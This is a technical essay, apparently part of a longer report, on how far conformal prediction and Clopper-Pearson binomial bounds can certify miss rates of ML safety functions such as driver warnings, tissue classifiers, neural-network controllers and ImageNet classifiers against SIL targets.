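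Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to j,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved this for split conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, connects it to the "tolerance regions" that statisticians have studied since the 1940s, and shows that it implies a marginal guarantee at ε + δ − εδ, the same sum as in the worst case of Bishop and colleagues. If the engineers use the highest calibration score as the threshold, j is zero and the condition shrinks to (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, the zero-failure rule.

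The same reasoning shows how much coverage varies from one calibration to the next. If no two scores tie, coverage after one calibration follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters n − j and j + 1. Its mean is the marginal coverage, and ties can only raise the coverage. When the mean is exactly 1 − ε, the variance is ε(1 − ε)/(n + 2), according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). At 90% coverage, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 1 point with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

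An engineer who calibrates once gets a single draw from this distribution of coverage, as Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas point out in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026). With 30 calibration examples and a target of 90%, they calculate a chance of about 15% that coverage is below 85%.

### A driver warning tuned on 30 dangerous examples

The warning system of Luo and colleagues alerts a driver when another car is about to come too close. The program Trajectron++ forecasts where nearby vehicles will go, and the system turns the forecast into a safety score. The score is based on distance, but cars in the direction of travel count as closer than cars to the side. A high score means the situation looks safe.

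The calibration uses only situations that really were dangerous. Each one is a demand, so the miss rate is a failure probability per demand. At the recycling plant, coverage was instead an average over both batteries and cartons. The guarantee also holds when the frequency of danger changes. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to make dangerous ones more common, the system performed much as before.

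With 30 dangerous examples and a 5% target, the rule sets the threshold at the highest safety score among the 30. The system gives no warning only if a new situation scores higher than all 30. A new dangerous situation has a 1 in 31 chance of doing so, or 3.2%, which meets the target.

Luo and colleagues used somewhat more data in their driving experiments. The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The researchers took one trajectory from each scene and repeated every experiment on 100 random splits of the data. The average miss rate always stayed within the theoretical bound of the chosen setting plus 1/(n + 1). On nuScenes, the system gave false alarms in well under 1%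 of safe situations.

They also tested a robot gripper that should warn when it is about to fail to pick up an object. At a 5% setting, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. When the researchers replaced its safety scores with random numbers, the miss rate was still within the bound, but the gripper gave false alarms on at least 90% of the successful grasps. The guarantee limits misses even for a worthless model, but such a model gives many more false alarms.

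These miss rates are averages over many calibrations. For a single calibration on 30 examples, the true miss rate exceeds 5% if all 30 fall among the 95% of dangerous situations with the lowest safety scores, which has a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In one calibration out of twenty, the true miss rate would be above 9.5%. Reducing the probability of exceeding 5% from 21% to 5% takes 59 examples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

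### Why Luo and colleagues prefer the average

Luo and colleagues knew that 30 successes can't prove with high confidence that a fixed system misses less than 5%. They chose the marginal guarantee mainly because data on dangerous situations is expensive. They estimate that the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/ε for the marginal guarantee and 1/ε² for the standard alternative. The 1/ε² estimate relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. For a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, it gives about 600 examples.

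That comparison greatly overstates how much data the stronger guarantee needs. Vovk had already called the Hoeffding version "somewhat crude" and given the exact binomial condition, which 59 examples satisfy. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) also derives a bound tighter than Hoeffding's when ε is small. The marginal guarantee needs at least 19 examples at 5%, so the stronger guarantee needs about three times as much data, rather than the 30 times that Hoeffding's inequality suggests.

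Luo and colleagues' other technical argument is that the marginal guarantee makes weaker assumptions. Moments from one drive resemble each other, so they aren't independent, but each may still be exchangeable with the calibration examples. This advantage is limited, because a calibration-conditional guarantee also bounds the miss probability of each later moment, however similar those moments are, provided that the calibration examples are independent of one another and of the later drive. Luo and colleagues came close to meeting this condition by taking one trajectory from each scene.

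They also point out that the marginal guarantee always holds, while the other guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. This is true, but only because the marginal figure is an average over all calibrations, including the bad ones.

Luo and colleagues argue that most drivers will never be in more than one collision, so a driver cares about the chance that the warning fails on that one occasion. They concede that the marginal guarantee is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, which also has to worry about many failures at once. They attribute such clusters to similarities between the situations, but cars that share a threshold can fail together even in unrelated situations. With 30 calibration examples, the chance of a miss is 3.2%, but once one car has missed a danger, the chance that the next car misses an unrelated one rises to 6.3%, because the first miss is evidence that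 the threshold is poor.

Luo and colleagues answer the concern about clusters with data from 100 splits of the Lyft dataset. The variance of the miss rate was always below 0.003, which they consider very low. But variance is in squared units, and the variance of 0.0019 at the 4% setting corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the setting itself. Some of this comes from the small test sets, since Hulsman shows that coverage measured on a finite test set varies more than the true coverage does. Even so, these figures don't show that a single calibration will reliably give a miss rate near 4%.

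### A tissue classifier calibrated on 10, 50 and 200 images

Kladny and colleagues measured the variation between calibrations directly. Their classifier sorts microscope images of the colon into nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They trained it on 10,000 images from a large public collection and divided the rest into two pools. They drew many calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images from one pool, and each set gave a threshold for 90% coverage. They then measured each threshold's actual coverage on the other pool.

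Average coverage across the calibration sets was above 90% at every set size, as the marginal guarantee implies. But 19% of the sets of size 10 gave coverage below 85%.

The theory predicts almost exactly this figure. For 10 images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 10th-lowest score (11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up), which is the highest in the set. Coverage is below 85% only if all 10 come from the 85% of images with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The Beta distribution gives the corresponding probabilities for the larger sets.

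| Calibration images | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage assured with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11% | 82% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86% |

Average coverage hardly changes with the size of the calibration set, so a hospital that looked only at the marginal guarantee would see no reason to collect more than 10 images. Kladny and colleagues argue that this guarantee assumes that someone recalibrates the classifier on fresh images before each round of use. In practice, a hospital calibrates once, or very rarely, and then uses the same threshold for many patients. If the calibration images were an unlucky draw, coverage is lower for all of those patients.

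The last column of the table is low because the thresholds were chosen to make the *average* coverage 90%. A hospital that wants 90% coverage with 95% confidence can choose a stricter threshold. If it uses the highest score, 29 images are enough, but coverage would then average 96.7%, so doctors would see longer lists of possible tissue types. With 200 images, the hospital could use the 188th-lowest score and average 93.5%, which would shorten the lists for the same assurance. Kladny and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say the calibration-conditional guarantee is useful only with very large calibration sets.

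Other researchers have turned this idea into a procedure. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a correction that finds the least strict threshold that gives the coverage and confidence a user wants. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose their own guarantee for a single calibrated system and provide software for it. One of their examples is aircraft design, where engineers may want a separate error estimate for each region of the airframe, but data is expensive and sparse in some regions.

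### From 5% to integrity targets

The marginal condition can hold only if 1/(n + 1) is at most ε, so the calibration set needs at least (1 − ε)/ε examples, which is one fewer than 1/ε (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). For the upper edges of the four SIL bands, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the minimum is 9, 99, 999 and 9,999 demands. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) fitted a warning system for a small drone to 25 unsafe flights, which is too few to guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26.

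With fewer examples than the minimum, the system can meet the target only by raising alarms when nothing is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule based on the ranking of scores must give false alarms in at least a share 1 − (n + 1)ε of safe situations. For n = 30 examples and a target of ε = 10⁻³, that share is 97%, and a driver would presumably switch such a system off.

Even with the required minimum number of calibration examples, the system that goes into service may well miss its target. With 999 demands and the highest score as the threshold, the chance that the true miss probability exceeds 10⁻³ is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. This chance is nearly the same for any small target ε, because (1 − ε) raised to the power 1/ε approaches 1/e. Doubling the number of examples, with the threshold still at the highest score, reduces the chance to about 14%, and tripling it reduces the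 chance to 5%.

The shortfall is usually modest, though. In the same example, the miss probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻³ in about 14% of calibrations, but 10⁻² in only one in 23,000. A developer who aims for the edge of the SIL 3 band with a marginal guarantee therefore has more than a one in three chance of a pfd in the SIL 2 band, and almost no chance of a worse one. This assumes that the demands in service resemble the calibration set.

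More data doesn't reduce the 37% chance of exceeding the target if the developer keeps using the marginal rule. With 9,999 demands, the rule allows nine to score above the threshold, and the chance rises to 46%. This happens because the rule relaxes the threshold until the average miss probability is back at 10⁻³. The miss probability will be closer to the target, with a standard deviation of about a third of the target, but it is almost as likely to be above the target as below.

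A strict target also requires a better model. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) used the marginal rule to calibrate two camera-based detectors, with three ways of scoring each image. At an allowed miss rate of 5%, between 1.2% and 3.0% of harmless images set off the alarm. At 1%, between 6.7% and 21.9% did. One detector found nothing in some images of small fires and faint smoke, so their score was zero, and only a threshold that raises the alarm for every image would catch them. If a detector finds nothing in more than one fire in a thousand, it cannot meet a target of 10⁻³, however many images the developer collects.

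### When an average over calibrations is enough

The average is a reasonable basis for a claim when there are many calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer supplies sorting machines to 1,000 recycling plants and calibrates each one on site, because the cameras, lighting and waste differ between plants. If each machine is calibrated on its own 999 batteries, and each plant handles about the same number of batteries, the expected share of missed batteries across all the plants is at most 10⁻³. An insurer covering every plant could use that figure. But about 370 of the machines would miss more than 10⁻³ of their batteries, and about 50 would miss more than 3 × 10⁻³. Better machines elsewhere don't protect the workers at those plants, and an assessor approving one machine needs a statement about that machine.

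A driver warning is different because the manufacturer would normally calibrate once and copy the threshold to every car. Suppose the threshold comes from 30 examples, and 100,000 cars each meet one dangerous situation, unrelated to the others. The expected number of misses is about 3,200. If each car were calibrated separately, the total would almost certainly be between 3,000 and 3,500. With a shared threshold, there is a one in twenty chance that it exceeds 9,500. The marginal guarantee is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer can't use it to judge how bad a single software release might be.

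The two arrangements carry the same risk for one driver who meets one dangerous situation, so the argument of Luo and colleagues holds in that case. The 3.2% is the chance of a miss before anyone knows how the calibration turned out, which is close to the expected pfd that a risk calculation uses. That figure is not enough when the same system faces many demands, or when a regulator has to decide whether to allow the system on the road.

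A calibration-conditional guarantee accounts for an unlucky calibration batch, but it still averages over all kinds of demand. At a 5% target, Sandireddy's detectors caught only about 91% or 92% of the images that showed smoke without flames, and a higher catch rate on images that showed both offset the shortfall. Smoke without flames may be the most important case for an early warning system.

A developer can also calibrate first and then test the frozen system on fresh examples. *Conformal Tradeoffs* recommends such an audit because it measures things that coverage doesn't determine, such as how often the system makes a definite decision and how often it defers. But an audit is an inefficient way to strengthen a marginal guarantee. A claim of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence would take 2,995 demands without a miss, and a system calibrated on the minimum of 999 has only a 25% chance of passing that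 test. Using those 2,995 demands for calibration instead, with the highest score as the threshold, would support the same claim without any further test.

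## Whether coverage bounds the failure rate of neural-network controllers

The driver warning and the tissue classifier needed calibration data to set a threshold. A trained controller that steers a car or lands a rocket may have no threshold left to set, and engineers mainly want to know how often it will fail. They can simulate many runs and count the failures, much as the testers did at Sizewell B.

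Some robotics researchers have used conformal prediction to turn such counts into safety guarantees. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that these guarantees are invalid and name three papers they consider wrong. They are right that coverage is not a failure rate. However, the failure bounds in the three papers come from the same formula as the standard method Coppola and Mazo recommend.

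### The three criticised papers

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) use DeepReach, a program that trains a neural network to assign a value to every starting state of a system. A positive value means that the system can avoid failure from that state, and the network also supplies the control commands to do so. Because the network makes errors, Lin and Bansal count a state as safe only if its value is above a cutoff. They then draw random states from this "safe set", simulate a run from each, and count the runs that fail.

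Lin and Bansal's main example has three vehicles that must not collide. Of 3,684,118 runs, 731 were unsafe, from which they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the safe set really is safe. Under the zero-failure rule, 3,684,118 is the smallest number of runs that would support an ε of 10⁻⁵ with a δ of 10⁻¹⁶. An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no failures. Tolerating some failures lowered the assured safety from 99.999% to 99.974%, but it let them enlarge the safe set from 56% to 81% of all states. They also certified safe sets for the vehicles and for two rocket-landing tasks at an ε of 10⁻⁴, again with a δ of 10⁻¹⁶.

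*Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024) applies the method to a simulated car with slipping wheels and a simulated four-legged robot. It certifies safe sets at an ε of 10⁻² and 10⁻³, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. It doesn't report the number of verification runs, but the zero-failure rule requires at least 2,292 for an ε of 10⁻² and 23,015 for 10⁻³. The paper calls the two settings "99% and 99.9% confidence levels", but those percentages are values of 1 − ε. The confidence, 1 − δ, is far higher.

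Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, used much smaller samples. Their method works for any controller, but their experiments tested fixed sequences of motor commands rather than neural networks. In one experiment, they used 100 runs to bound, at 80% confidence, the probability that a simulated four-legged robot would fail to keep its body within a certain range of heights. In another, they used 10 runs to test, at 80% confidence, whether a plan succeeds at least 70% of the time. A plan passes if at most one run fails. They repeated the test 1,000 times on each of 20 plans, and every plan with a true success rate below 70% passed less than 20% of the time, as the theory requires.

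### An example with two calibration runs

Coppola and Mazo argue from an example in which engineers simulate two runs of a controller with an unknown failure probability b. A safe run scores 0 and an unsafe run scores 1. They use the lower of the two runs' scores as the conformal threshold. The prediction set for a third run contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold. If at least one of the simulated runs was safe, the threshold is 0 and the set contains only "safe". If both were unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe".

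The calibration-conditional guarantee for this rule is coverage of at least 1 − ε with confidence ε². If ε is 0.8, coverage is at least 20% with 64% confidence. This guarantee is too weak to be useful, but the small numbers are easy to check. Suppose the controller is terrible and b is 0.9.

| Calibration runs | Probability | Prediction set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 81% | "safe or unsafe" | 100% |
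| At least one safe | 19% | "safe" | 10% |

Coverage reaches the required 20% in 81% of calibrations, above the guaranteed 64%. But in all of those calibrations the set is "safe or unsafe", which is true of any run of any controller. Whenever the set is informative, its coverage is below 20%.

Suppose the engineers see one safe run and one unsafe run, so the set is "safe". They might conclude with 64% confidence that the controller fails at most 80% of the time, but it actually fails 90% of the time. Coppola and Mazo infer that the theorem guarantees that the set is correct but does not estimate b.

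Lin and Bansal score a run by how close it comes to a collision, rather than with a 0 or a 1, but the problem remains. If the controller is bad enough, the prediction set extends past the point of collision and includes crashes as well as safe runs.

### Why the calibration still limits the failure rate

Even so, a calibration provides evidence about b, because it rarely produces the set "safe" when b is above ε. That set then has coverage 1 − b, which is below the target, so under the guarantee at most a share δ of calibrations can produce it. In the example, the limit is 36% and the actual share is 19%.

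The engineers can turn this into a rule. If the set is "safe", they report that b is at most ε. If it is "safe or unsafe", they report only that b is between 0 and 1. If b is at most ε, the report is always true. If b is greater than ε, the report is false only when the set is "safe", which happens with probability at most δ. The rule therefore meets Coppola and Mazo's own definition of a valid confidence interval, which must contain the true b with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever b is.

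The confidence applies to the whole rule, including the calibrations in which it returns the useless interval from 0 to 1. Coppola and Mazo object that the interval from 0 to 0.8 can never contain 0.9. They are right, but the same is true of any interval that misses the true value. Their unqualified "no" to whether this kind of conformal prediction can provide a valid interval is therefore too strong, although the interval is crude.

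### Choosing ε after the runs

Coppola and Mazo also object to Lin and Bansal's use of Vovk's theorem, which requires engineers to fix ε and the number of scores allowed above the threshold before they see the calibration data. Lin and Bansal instead counted their unsafe runs first, set the threshold so that exactly those 731 runs lay above it, and calculated ε from the result.

Moving the threshold to exclude whatever failures occurred breaks the theorem's conditions. The prediction set then includes a crash only if every run fails, so the uninformative sets that kept the guarantee true for bad controllers disappear. Coverage of the safe outcomes is fixed at 1 − b, whereas Lin and Bansal describe the safe share of the set as following a Beta distribution.

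The number they calculated is still valid because it matches the upper limit of a confidence interval for a proportion, which the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934 and which does not depend on prediction sets. To find this limit after k failures in a set of independent runs, the engineer takes the binomial sum from the calibration-conditional guarantee, replaces the number of failures allowed in advance with k, and finds the largest ε at which the sum is still at least δ. This is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. The engineer calculates ε from the data, so it does not have to be chosen in advance. The bound falls below the true failure rate only if the count of failures is unusually low, and the counts low enough to cause this have a combined probability below δ.

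For 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, the Clopper-Pearson bound at 90% confidence is 2.08 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to Lin and Bansal's 99.979%. At their much stricter δ of 10⁻¹⁶, the same runs would still give a bound of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. So if the safe set is chosen before the runs, only the justification needs correcting. Lin and Bansal also derive the formula from scenario optimisation, a method for making decisions from random samples. Coppola and Mazo don't discuss that derivation, though it also relies on the observed count.

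The bound needs a correction if the engineers try many cutoffs and keep one that passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. At Lin and Bansal's confidence level the correction hardly matters, because with a million candidate sets the chance that any of the bounds is wrong would be at most 10⁻¹⁰. With the δ of 10⁻¹⁰ that Chilakamarri and colleagues used, that chance would be at most 10⁻⁷ with a thousand candidates.

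Vincent and colleagues prove that if 20 plans each have a bound calculated at 80% confidence, choosing the plan with the best bound can, in the worst case, reduce the confidence in that bound to about 1%. In an experiment with a simulated robot hand turning an egg, they ran each of 20 plans 30 times and calculated each bound at 98.9% confidence, which restored 80% confidence in the chosen plan's bound. A developer who trains 20 networks and submits the one with the best test result needs the same correction.

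### The case for Vincent and colleagues

Coppola and Mazo's criticism is weakest against Vincent and colleagues, who prove their failure bound directly from the binomial distribution. Vincent and colleagues identify it as the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound and remark that conformal prediction on pass-or-fail data reduces to the same result. Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved this remark.

Whether they have depends on what "reduces" means. A single prediction set, with ε fixed beforehand, shows only whether the controller passes at that ε. But an engineer can check every possible ε using the same runs, and the smallest ε at which the controller passes is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Vincent and colleagues point out a similar equivalence for their 70% test, where ranking the scores and bounding the failure probability lead to the same decision. Their remark is right in this sense, and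 their failure bound does not depend on it.

None of the three groups appears to have published a reply or correction. The International Conference on Machine Learning listed the critical paper in 2026 with its claim unchanged, under the names Coppola and Espinosa, evidently the same two people. Researchers in the field have kept using conformal prediction. In their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024, revised August 2025), Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues recommend it for checking learned controllers before deployment because it is simple, general and efficient.

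### Wording for an assessor

Suppose Lin and Bansal had followed Vovk's theorem strictly by fixing an ε of about 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ and an allowance of 731 failures before the first run. The table compares what they could have reported, at 90% confidence, for different numbers of failures.

| Unsafe runs out of 3,684,118 | Conformal prediction set | Clopper-Pearson upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | "safe" | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
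| 731 | "safe" | 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 732 | "safe or unsafe" | 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | "safe or unsafe" | 2.83 × 10⁻⁴ |

A single extra failure makes the prediction set useless but barely changes the binomial bound. If the controller performs much better than expected, only the binomial bound improves.

For the binomial bound, the developer could tell an assessor, "If this controller failed on more than 2.08 in 10,000 starts like those we simulated, we would have had at most a 10% chance of seeing so few failures." For the conformal guarantee, the developer could say, "If we repeated the calibration many times, in at least 90% of cases our list of possible outcomes would include the true outcome for at least 99.979% of new runs." An assessor given the second statement would have to ask whether the list was "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and whether the developer had fixed ε beforehand.

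The binomial bound is therefore the better choice for a frozen controller with pass-or-fail runs, because it uses the actual number of failures and gives the quantity used in a safety calculation.

Neither statement covers the difference between simulation and reality. Lin and Bansal's figure is a share of randomly drawn starting states, and vehicles in service may start from a different mix. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, which they concede is never true. They also offer a version of the bound with a margin for the mismatch, but admit that the right margin may be hard to specify. If the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one by up to 10⁻³, the margin raises the bound from 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, and more simulations could not bring it below 10⁻³.

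Conformal prediction is more useful when the calibration data determine a value that the controller uses while it runs. Chilakamarri and colleagues switch from the ordinary controller to a safety controller when the robot's predicted value falls below their cutoff. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a calibration-conditional guarantee to bound a score that compares predictions with actual outcomes. However, its guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality, so an ε of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million calibration examples instead of 2,995.

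## Prediction sets at high coverage on ImageNet

Engineers have to improve a trained controller to make it fail less often, but with an image classifier they have the easier option of adding labels to the prediction sets, which can only raise coverage. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) asked whether this could provide the strong guarantees that safety-critical applications require. They applied conformal prediction to the leading models of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "pier" and "barbershop", and concluded that it could not. They supported this finding with a simple connection between prediction sets and top-k accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the k labels with the highest predicted probabilities.

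### Why strict targets need long lists

Suppose the software adds labels to each list in order of probability, as at the recycling plant. A list of at most k labels can contain the true one only if that label is in the model's top k. If no list is longer than k, coverage therefore can't exceed top-k accuracy. Longer lists can raise coverage above that level, but by no more than their share of all lists, so

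share of lists with more than k labels ≥ (1 − ε) − top-k accuracy.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, and the best, EVA-02, gave the recorded label for 91.3% of images. For an ε of 10⁻⁴, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band for rare demands, at least 8.7% of EVA-02's prediction sets would need more than one label. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* reports a best top-5 accuracy of about 99%, so roughly one set in a hundred would need more than five labels.

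A classifier could achieve these minimums only if its probabilities showed exactly which of its answers were wrong. In practice, classifiers give some wrong answers high probabilities, and the threshold has to allow for them. With 20,000 calibration images and a marginal target of 10⁻⁴, only one image may score above the threshold, so the image with the second-highest score sets it. If the classifier gave that image's correct label a probability of one in a million, every future list must include every label with at least that probability. For an ordinary photograph, that could mean hundreds of labels. The guarantee would still be valid, as it would be if every list contained all 1,000 labels.

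Some tasks have no complete list of possible answers to return. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) deals with models that trace the outlines of objects. If the user asks for more coverage than the model's candidate outlines can provide, its algorithm returns an error message.

In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) found that lists from a ResNet-50, an older network with 77% accuracy, averaged 32 labels at 99% coverage. A training method that rewards short lists reduced the average to 30 but lowered accuracy to 72%. Stronger networks produce much shorter lists at looser targets. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) reported an average of 1.29 labels for ViT-H-14, a large network, at 95% coverage, but a 5% miss rate is 500 times as high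 as 10⁻⁴.

### Acting on a list

A list with more than one label may force the system to stop for human input, and the average list length doesn't show how often this happens. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted the lists with more than one label. They compared a rule that keeps the average list short with one that produces as many single-label lists as possible. The second rule gives one label when the classifier's top probability is high enough and all 1,000 labels otherwise. Their own method is a compromise between the two.

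| Network, at 95% coverage | Rule | Average labels | Lists with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Short lists | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Compromise | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| ResNet-152 | One label or all | 249 | 24.9% |
| ViT-H-14 | Short lists | 1.29 | 22.4% |
| ViT-H-14 | Compromise | 1.36 | 17.5% |
| ViT-H-14 | One label or all | 136 | 13.5% |

Even with the better network and the most favourable rule, the system would hand 13.5% of images to a person. On a line that photographs one item per second, that is almost 500 manual checks an hour.

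Coverage is also below 95% on the images that the system decides alone. A list of all 1,000 labels always contains the recorded one, so every miss falls on a single-label list. Misses make up 5% of all images but 5.8% of those with a single label. A stricter ε would reduce these errors, but the person would have to check more images.

Whether a person can use the list depends on its length and the time available, and nobody in a moving car has time to read even a short one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that well-designed conformal lists are shorter on average than fixed-length lists with the same coverage. But they can still be long. MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* gives the example of an animal classifier that lists 200 possible species out of 10,000, which is a lot for anyone to sift through.

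Large prediction sets are probably less of a problem for some safety functions than ImageNet results suggest, because a large set does no harm if every label in it requires the same action. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, for example, and a car should brake for all of them. At very strict targets, though, nearly every prediction set at the recycling plant may include "battery", and the belt would then divert nearly everything.

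### What 50,000 images can support

Researchers usually calibrate and test on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 labelled images. The smallest marginal claim these images can support under the 1/ε minimum is 1/50,001, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A test on all 50,000 without a miss would support a claim of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule. Both figures are within the SIL 4 band for rare demands, so in principle there is enough data for a very strong claim.

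Most studies can't use all the images for one purpose. Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 for tuning, 20,000 for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. With 20,000 images, the smallest miscoverage rates that can be claimed rise to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the marginal guarantee and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence.

Claims about a single class are far weaker because the validation set has only 50 images per class. That can support a marginal miss probability of about 2%, or 5.8% with 95% confidence. Good overall coverage doesn't ensure good coverage of each class. Kasa and Taylor calibrated a ResNet-152 for 90% coverage on a set of plant photographs in which a few species are very common. Overall coverage was 90%, but 72% of the species had lower coverage. Some of these shortfalls may be chance, because the rarest species have very few test images. Still, an engineer whose function must detect a particular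 class needs thousands of examples of that class, however many images of other classes are available.

### Wrong labels

All these figures depend on the recorded labels being correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a ResNet-50's predictions to pick out 5,440 suspicious labels in the validation set and showed each image to five crowdworkers. For 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. The true number is probably higher because nobody checked the other images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which reviews several relabelling studies, includes an estimate of about 20%.

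Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images, with the option of consulting AI models' predictions. By their counts, about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The error rate from Northcutt is roughly 1,000 times the smallest zero-miss claim and about 3,000 times the smallest marginal one. The rate from Volkov is roughly 2,000 times the smallest zero-miss claim and about 6,000 times the smallest marginal one.

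A conformal guarantee applies to the recorded label, so labelling errors limit what it implies about the true label. If the prediction sets miss the recorded label with probability ε, and a share η of the recorded labels is wrong, the sets may miss the true label with probability up to ε + η. With η at 12%, tightening ε from 10⁻² to 6 × 10⁻⁵ lowers this bound only from 13% to about 12%. The actual miss rate may be much lower, since a large set for a mislabelled photograph will often include the true label too, but engineers can't demonstrate this without correct labels. If an image shows nothing from the 1,000 classes, even a set containing every class has no correct answer.

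Wrong labels also make the lists longer. One ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier". A good classifier gives "pier" a low probability, so the photograph gets a high score, as if the classifier had made a bad mistake. At an ε of 10⁻⁴, the threshold depends on the highest scores, and many of these probably belong to mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models get wrong, have wrong labels. The estimate is rough, because it relies partly on a single annotator who found many images unclear.

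The negative result of Seferis and colleagues partly reflects errors in ImageNet's labels. In 1,428 of the cases Northcutt and colleagues checked, most of the workers agreed on a different label from the recorded one. If the workers were right, a perfect classifier would disagree with the record in all of those cases and have an apparent failure rate of 2.9%. A classifier could reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ on the original labels only by learning the mistakes as well. Networks do learn some of them. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse on the corrected labels for the same images.

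A developer can recheck by hand every image counted as a miss. This takes little work when misses are rare, and it removes the false failures, but it doesn't reveal cases where the classifier's output and the recorded label are wrong in the same way. Five such cases among 50,000 images would account for all the failures that a claim of 10⁻⁴ allows.

Careful labelling may not be enough to get below that number. In an earlier case study, Volkov's group looked at difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted the model's label or added it to their own. Even in MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels in 10,000, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is above the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻³.

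The problem is smaller where the label comes from something more reliable than a photograph. It is usually obvious whether a robot gripper dropped an object, and workers at the recycling plant could identify each item by hand before the camera films it.

### Where the images come from

Even if the labels are correct, the test images may not resemble those in service. Kasa and Taylor calibrated their ResNet-50 on half of the original validation set and tested it on ImageNet-V2, which contains 10,000 newer photographs collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Coverage fell from 99% to 97%, tripling the miss rate, even though the average prediction set grew from 32 labels to 51. A shift that added the same two percentage points to a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ would make it about 200 times as high.

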